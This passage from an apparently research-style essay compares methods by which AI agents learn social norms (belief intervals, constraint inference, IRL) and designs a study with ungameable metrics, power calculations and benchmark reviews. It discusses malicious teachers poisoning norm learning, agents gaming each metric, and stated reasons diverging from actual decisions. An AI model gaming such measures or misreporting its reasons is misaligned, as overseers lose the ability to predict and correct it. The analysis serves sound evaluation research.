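Constraint inference compares how likely the ten walks are with and without a ban. In the table, crossing the lawn always costs 4. The third column shows the probability a learner assigns to a ban if it starts at 50%, and the fourth shows the probability if it starts at 5%.

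| Cost of the path | Belief interval | Probability of a ban, starting at 50% | Probability of a ban, starting at 5% | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | [0.89, 1] | almost 100% | almost 100% | [0.89, 1] |
| 6 | [0.89, 1] | almost 100% | almost 100% | [0.79, 1] |
| 4 | [0.89, 1] | 99.9% | 98% | [0.45, 1] |
| 2 | [0.89, 1] | 78% | 16% | [0.11, 1] |
| 0 | [0.89, 1] | 55% | 6% | [0.02, 1] |

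The last column shows a possible compromise. If a walker would have crossed an unrestricted lawn with probability q, the learner records the walk as [q, 1] instead of [1, 1]. Walks that people would have taken anyway then leave most of the support uncommitted. But the learner now needs to know the walkers' rewards, so it loses one of the main advantages of belief intervals.

The unadjusted interval is sometimes the better guide. Suppose the path costs 2 and there is a ban. The belief-interval learner will keep off the lawn, while a constraint learner that started at 5% may cross it. If there is no ban, the belief-interval learner will avoid the lawn needlessly. The walkers behave almost identically in both cases, so the better method depends on how common such bans are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

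The methods also respond differently when an eleventh person crosses the lawn. The belief interval falls to [0.71, 0.80], but it would have ended at [0.89, 0.98] if that person had come first. Order does not affect a constraint learner's result. One crossing rules out a hard ban whenever it occurs, but leaves most of the support for a soft ban.

### Where each method should do well

The table gives predictions for nine situations. "Constraint inference" includes the versions with soft constraints, unknown rewards or memory where the situation requires them.

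| Situation | Method expected to do better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | Belief intervals, unless someone gave up a lot to comply | The interval stays wide, but one costly choice can be strong evidence for a constraint |
| Compliance that costs nothing | Neither from behaviour alone | People act the same way with or without the norm |
| Some people break the norm | Soft constraint inference | It can weigh a violation against what the violator gained |
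| Uncertain context | Belief intervals with uncommitted support | They can record doubt about where an observation belongs |
| Norms that depend on history | Constraint inference or IRL with memory | It can search for the past events that matter |
| People with different preferences | Constraint inference with varied rewards | People with different goals are tempted by different violations |
| Speech or sanctions available | Belief intervals | They can use a statement without a model of anyone's rewards |
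| Malicious teachers | Neither, without some rules that evidence cannot change | Both depend on honest evidence |
| States that nobody visits | Belief intervals, as a warning to ask | An interval of [0, 1] shows that there is no evidence |

Some of these advantages depend on details that a designer can change. For example, the 2017 update narrowed intervals in the wrong place when an agent misjudged its context. The prediction for uncertain contexts applies only if the learner leaves some support uncommitted. Bayesian constraint learners can also report uncertainty, which would reduce the advantage of intervals when there are few observations.

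Shah and colleagues found that their constraint learner inferred the most false bans when it had only one demonstration. Of the four thresholds they tried, the highest, 2.0, produced the fewest false bans. With a single group of demonstrators, however, this threshold requires a ban to remove 86% of the remaining probability. The learner would then barely detect the ban on the lawn if the path cost 6 and would miss it if the path cost 4, however many walkers it watched. A belief-interval learner does not have to choose between false bans and missed ones, because a single yes moves its interval only to [0.2, 1].

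Malicious teachers can choose what to say and when to say it. Suppose five carers say that locking residents in their rooms is forbidden, and five pranksters say that it is not. With a weight of 0.2, the interval for the ban ends at [0.67, 0.78] if the carers speak last and at [0.22, 0.33] if the pranksters do. Making a constraint learner infer a false ban on crossing the lawn takes more effort, because the pranksters have to take the long path themselves. Removing a true hard ban is much easier, because one prankster crossing once is enough.

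Olson argues that systems which learn norms purely from evidence behave ethically only if they are lucky enough to receive ethical inputs. He proposes moral guard rails that do not depend on testimony, and he calls for tests of how much a system relies on luck. Such a test could raise the share of dishonest teachers from 0% to 50% and record when the learner first accepts a seriously harmful act. The test should also include harmless local customs, because guard rails that block all unusual teaching would prevent the learner from learning these customs.

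### A study with equal information

Testing these predictions would require worlds in which the experimenters know the norms. Each world should have a twin with the same layout and rewards but without the norm. A learner that infers a ban on the lawn in both twins has learned a habit rather than a norm. NormGym, the test environment of Li and colleagues, might be a good starting point because its norms are arbitrary and it already separates what an agent can do from what it may do. The experimenters would have to add demonstrators with known rewards and make some sanctions rare or private.

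Giving the learners equal information is difficult because the methods accept different inputs. The experimenters could give every learner the same trajectories, remarks, rebukes and list of candidate norms. They would need to fix two conversion rules before seeing any results. One would specify how strongly an act is evidence for a norm, so that the belief-interval learner can use trajectories. The other would specify how likely a remark is if the norm exists and if it does not, so that the constraint learner can use speech. For example, if speakers are right 90% of the time, a remark that the lawn is off limits multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

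If only the constraint learner receives the demonstrators' rewards, any advantage it has may come from the extra information. So the study could test both learners with the true rewards, with rewards estimated from a place without the norm, and with no rewards. The adjusted interval would let the belief-interval learner use rewards when it has them. Without rewards, the constraint learner would have to infer them.

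All learners should use the same planner and have the same opportunities to ask questions. If a learner gives an interval, the planner could use the rule from the lounge shortcut example and ask when the benefit of acting lies between the lowest and highest expected penalties. If nobody can answer, the planner would use the highest expected penalty. If a learner gives a single probability, the planner would ask whenever asking is worth more than acting or refraining. The experimenters should also test each interval learner with only the midpoint of its interval. Both versions would have the same evidence, so any difference between them would come from the range.

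Experimenters should test a hybrid of written rules, reward-based learning and belief intervals with every combination of its parts switched on and off, which makes eight versions. Removing only one part at a time could be misleading, because if a written rule and a learned constraint both prevent the same violations, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both would allow the violations. When experimenters switch off the intervals, they should substitute a single probability so that the planner still works.

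The final tests should use contexts that the learners have not seen. Some should be new rooms where a familiar norm still applies, and others should be rooms where it does not, to detect learners that apply every norm everywhere. The agent's own incentives should also change between learning and testing, to expose norms that the learner missed because the demonstrators had no incentive to break them, as the delivery robot missed the ban on the lawn.

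### Measures that an agent cannot easily exploit

No single measure is enough, because an agent can do well on almost any of them without learning the norms.

| Measure | How to calculate it | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | share of runs with at least one violation | do nothing |
| Needless restraint | share of worthwhile, permitted acts that the agent avoids | ignore all norms |
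| Norms recovered | share of real norms found, and share of inferred norms that are real | infer everything, or only the most obvious norm |
| Calibration | match between stated confidence and the truth | give the same vague answer every time |
| Reward kept | reward before any violation, divided by the reward of an agent that knows and obeys the norms | take only safe, familiar routes |
| Questions asked | average number per run | never ask |

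F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares in the third row. If R is the share of real norms that the learner finds, and P is the share of its inferred norms that are real, then F1 is 2PR / (P + R). The newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard found 83% of the norms, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so its F1 was about 0.46. Shah and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.907 for their method with two groups and 0.891 with one. These scores come from different tasks, so they are not evidence that either method is better.

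The experimenters should compare which acts the norms allow and forbid, since two norms with different wording may forbid the same acts. This would avoid penalising the newcomer for its redundant rules about cleaning the river, while the measure of needless restraint would still show its harmful mistakes.

Calibration is harder to compare because the 2017 intervals estimate how many people endorse a norm, while constraint inference usually estimates whether the norm exists. Experimenters could ask every learner for the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group would object to a given act. They could then score each interval by adding its width to ten times the distance by which it misses the true share, with lower scores being better. An agent that always answers [0, 1], which expresses complete ignorance, would score 1. On the survey share for talking in the library, the agent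 that knew its context scores 0.37, while the agent that misjudged its context scores 1.71, which is worse than the score for complete ignorance.

### How many runs the study needs

Suppose one method breaks a norm in 10% of runs and another in 20%. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

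n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per method. With 100 runs per method, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 52%.

| Violation rates | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
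| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Even if the two methods were equally good in all nine situations, nine independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false difference, would have a 37% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% risk among the nine tests solves this but raises the number of runs needed to about 330 per method in each situation.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but 200 test runs of one trained agent all depend on the policy it learned, which may be unusually good or bad. If each agent is tested 40 times and the correlation between runs of the same agent is 0.1, the study needs 4.9 times as many runs, or about 980 from 25 separately trained agents. At 50 hours per agent, as in the supermarket, training 25 IRL agents would take 1,250 hours.

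Small worlds make this more practical. On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues' method took 0.69 seconds, and their version of Anwar and colleagues' neural-network method took 8.9 seconds. An initial study could therefore use hundreds of training runs in small worlds, then repeat only the most informative comparisons in larger ones.

### What constraint-inference benchmarks supply

Researchers already have some of the parts for such a study. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents five robot tasks with a limit on where the robot may go, and two driving tasks based on recordings of German motorways. In one driving task, the car may not exceed 40 metres per second, and in the other it must stay at least 20 metres from other cars. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues used agents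 trained with knowledge of the chosen limits as demonstrators. Researchers can therefore check a learned constraint against the true one.

They compared four methods. The first, an adversarial method adapted from imitation learning, lowers the reward for behaviour that looks unlike the demonstrations. The second trains a classifier to separate demonstrated behaviour from the agent's own. The third is the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues. Liu and colleagues developed the fourth, which learns a probability distribution over how far each action is permitted and requires the agent to satisfy every constraint sampled from it. The table shows the percentage of the 100 test runs that included a violation.

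| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Neural network | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah robot | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walking robot | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimming robot | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

The distribution method had the lowest average violation rate, 23%, just below the adversarial method's 25%. Liu and colleagues also measured feasible reward, the reward an agent collects before it violates a constraint. The distribution method had the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks. On the motorway, the adversarial method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest rewards, so the violation rate alone would have been a poor guide to the best method.

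They report that the difference between 24% and 31% on the speed task is statistically significant, using a test that compares matched runs. Without matching, an experiment would need about 630 runs per method to reliably detect a difference of that size. Giving every learner the same starting positions and traffic therefore makes a comparison more sensitive without requiring more runs.

The benchmark also tests learning from imperfect demonstrators, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories. The learners committed more violations as this share rose, especially with the adversarial and classifier methods. The neural-network method was the most robust, but it also became much worse at 80%.

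Liu and colleagues created these violations by making the demonstrators act randomly. People in a hurry, by contrast, cut across a lawn where it saves them the most time, so their violations are concentrated where the evidence for a norm would otherwise be strongest. The comparison of learning situations should include these motivated violators as well as random ones.

Liu and colleagues wanted the constraints in their benchmark to matter, so they chose limits that an agent would break to earn more reward. The benchmark therefore leaves out cases where an agent can comply without giving up reward. This is reasonable for testing whether a method works at all, but it favours constraint inference in any comparison with belief intervals. The two measures also don't test whether the learned distribution is calibrated, even though the new method's main purpose is to represent uncertainty.

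In the later test by Papadopoulos and Vouros, which used human demonstrations, no method was best on all four tasks. By their own criteria, their method did best at reaching a goal and pressing buttons, the distribution method did best at circling within boundaries, and an imitation method did best at pushing an object.

On the task of reaching a goal, the distribution method had an average violation cost of 63.0, higher than the 49.2 of an ordinary agent that ignored constraints. However, the two used different reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that ignored constraints but used the distribution method's algorithm and settings had a cost of 57.2. Given the variation between runs, the method probably made little difference on this task. The study proposed here should therefore also compare each learner with the same planner without norms.

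Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method three times and ran 40 test episodes each time. On the button task, the standard deviation of their method's cost across the three training runs was 73, larger than the average cost. With so few training runs, the differences between methods on this task are very uncertain.

These benchmarks could supply environments, demonstrators and constraint learners for the comparison. They do not test whether a method can learn from remarks or rebukes, handle uncertainty about which context applies, or learn norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as the care robot's consent rule.

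### Testing the purpose behind a norm

A learner can apply a norm correctly in every familiar context and still miss its purpose. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) gives the example of a shopper who takes 12 enormous cases of bottles to a checkout for "12 items or less". The shopper obeys the sign but defeats its purpose, which is presumably to keep the queue short. Conversely, a driver at a red light who moves out of the way of a speeding car breaks the rule but serves its purpose of preventing harm.

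Arnold and Scheutz argue that IRL is poorly suited to such cases. An IRL learner that has never seen anyone push a pedestrian out of the path of a truck has no incentive to do so, unless its learned reward happens to include the harm to the pedestrian. They support the argument with invented scenarios rather than an experiment.

The exception in their argument matters because a reward for preventing injuries could generalise to the truck, while an interval of [0.9, 1] for "pushing people is forbidden" could not. A belief interval does not include the reason for the norm, and the wording of an explicit norm includes it only if someone adds it.

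Arnold and Scheutz propose that an agent should learn four things:

1. how features of a situation indicate which norm context it belongs to;
2. which norms apply in that context, in an explicit form;
3. which of those norms to follow when they conflict;
4. which actions best achieve its goals within the norms it has chosen to follow.

They consider only the fourth problem solved. The list helps diagnose errors. For example, an agent that waits in a queue during a fire could have failed to recognise the emergency, or recognised it but ranked the norms wrongly. A tester could distinguish these errors by telling the agent about the fire and checking whether it still waits.

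To test whether an agent has learned the purpose of a norm, experimenters could hold back from training some situations in which the wording and the purpose conflict. For the checkout sign, one customer might have 12 huge cases, and another might have 13 identical yoghurts that the cashier can scan in a second. The test should also include ordinary situations, in which the agent ought to follow the wording. Otherwise, an agent that treats every inconvenience as an exception would score well.

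People would have to judge which answers are right, and they might disagree. Arnold and Scheutz point out that someone who follows a norm in an odd way is more likely to provoke rolled eyes than a formal sanction. The experimenters should therefore record how many people object and how strongly, instead of marking each case right or wrong. An agent should lose few points for choosing either option when people are evenly divided, and many more for a mistake when nearly everyone agrees.

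Arnold and Scheutz doubt that any practical number of human comparisons could capture requests as broad as "show her some respect". The same doubt applies to any practical number of test cases. A good score on 100 cases shows that the agent's judgements match people's on similar cases, but the agent may have learned the patterns in those judgements without learning the reasons for them. Publishing the cases would make this problem worse, because later systems could train on them.

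As a further check, the experimenters could ask the agent before each new case what the norm is for, then give its explanation to people who have not seen its behaviour and ask them to predict its decision. Suppose the agent says that the checkout limit exists to keep the line moving, then turns away the customer with 13 yoghurts while nobody else is waiting. The explanation would have led people to expect the opposite, so it does not describe how the agent decides. Accurate predictions would mean that the people around the agent can use its stated reasons to anticipate and correct what it does, though they would not prove that it understands the norm's purpose.
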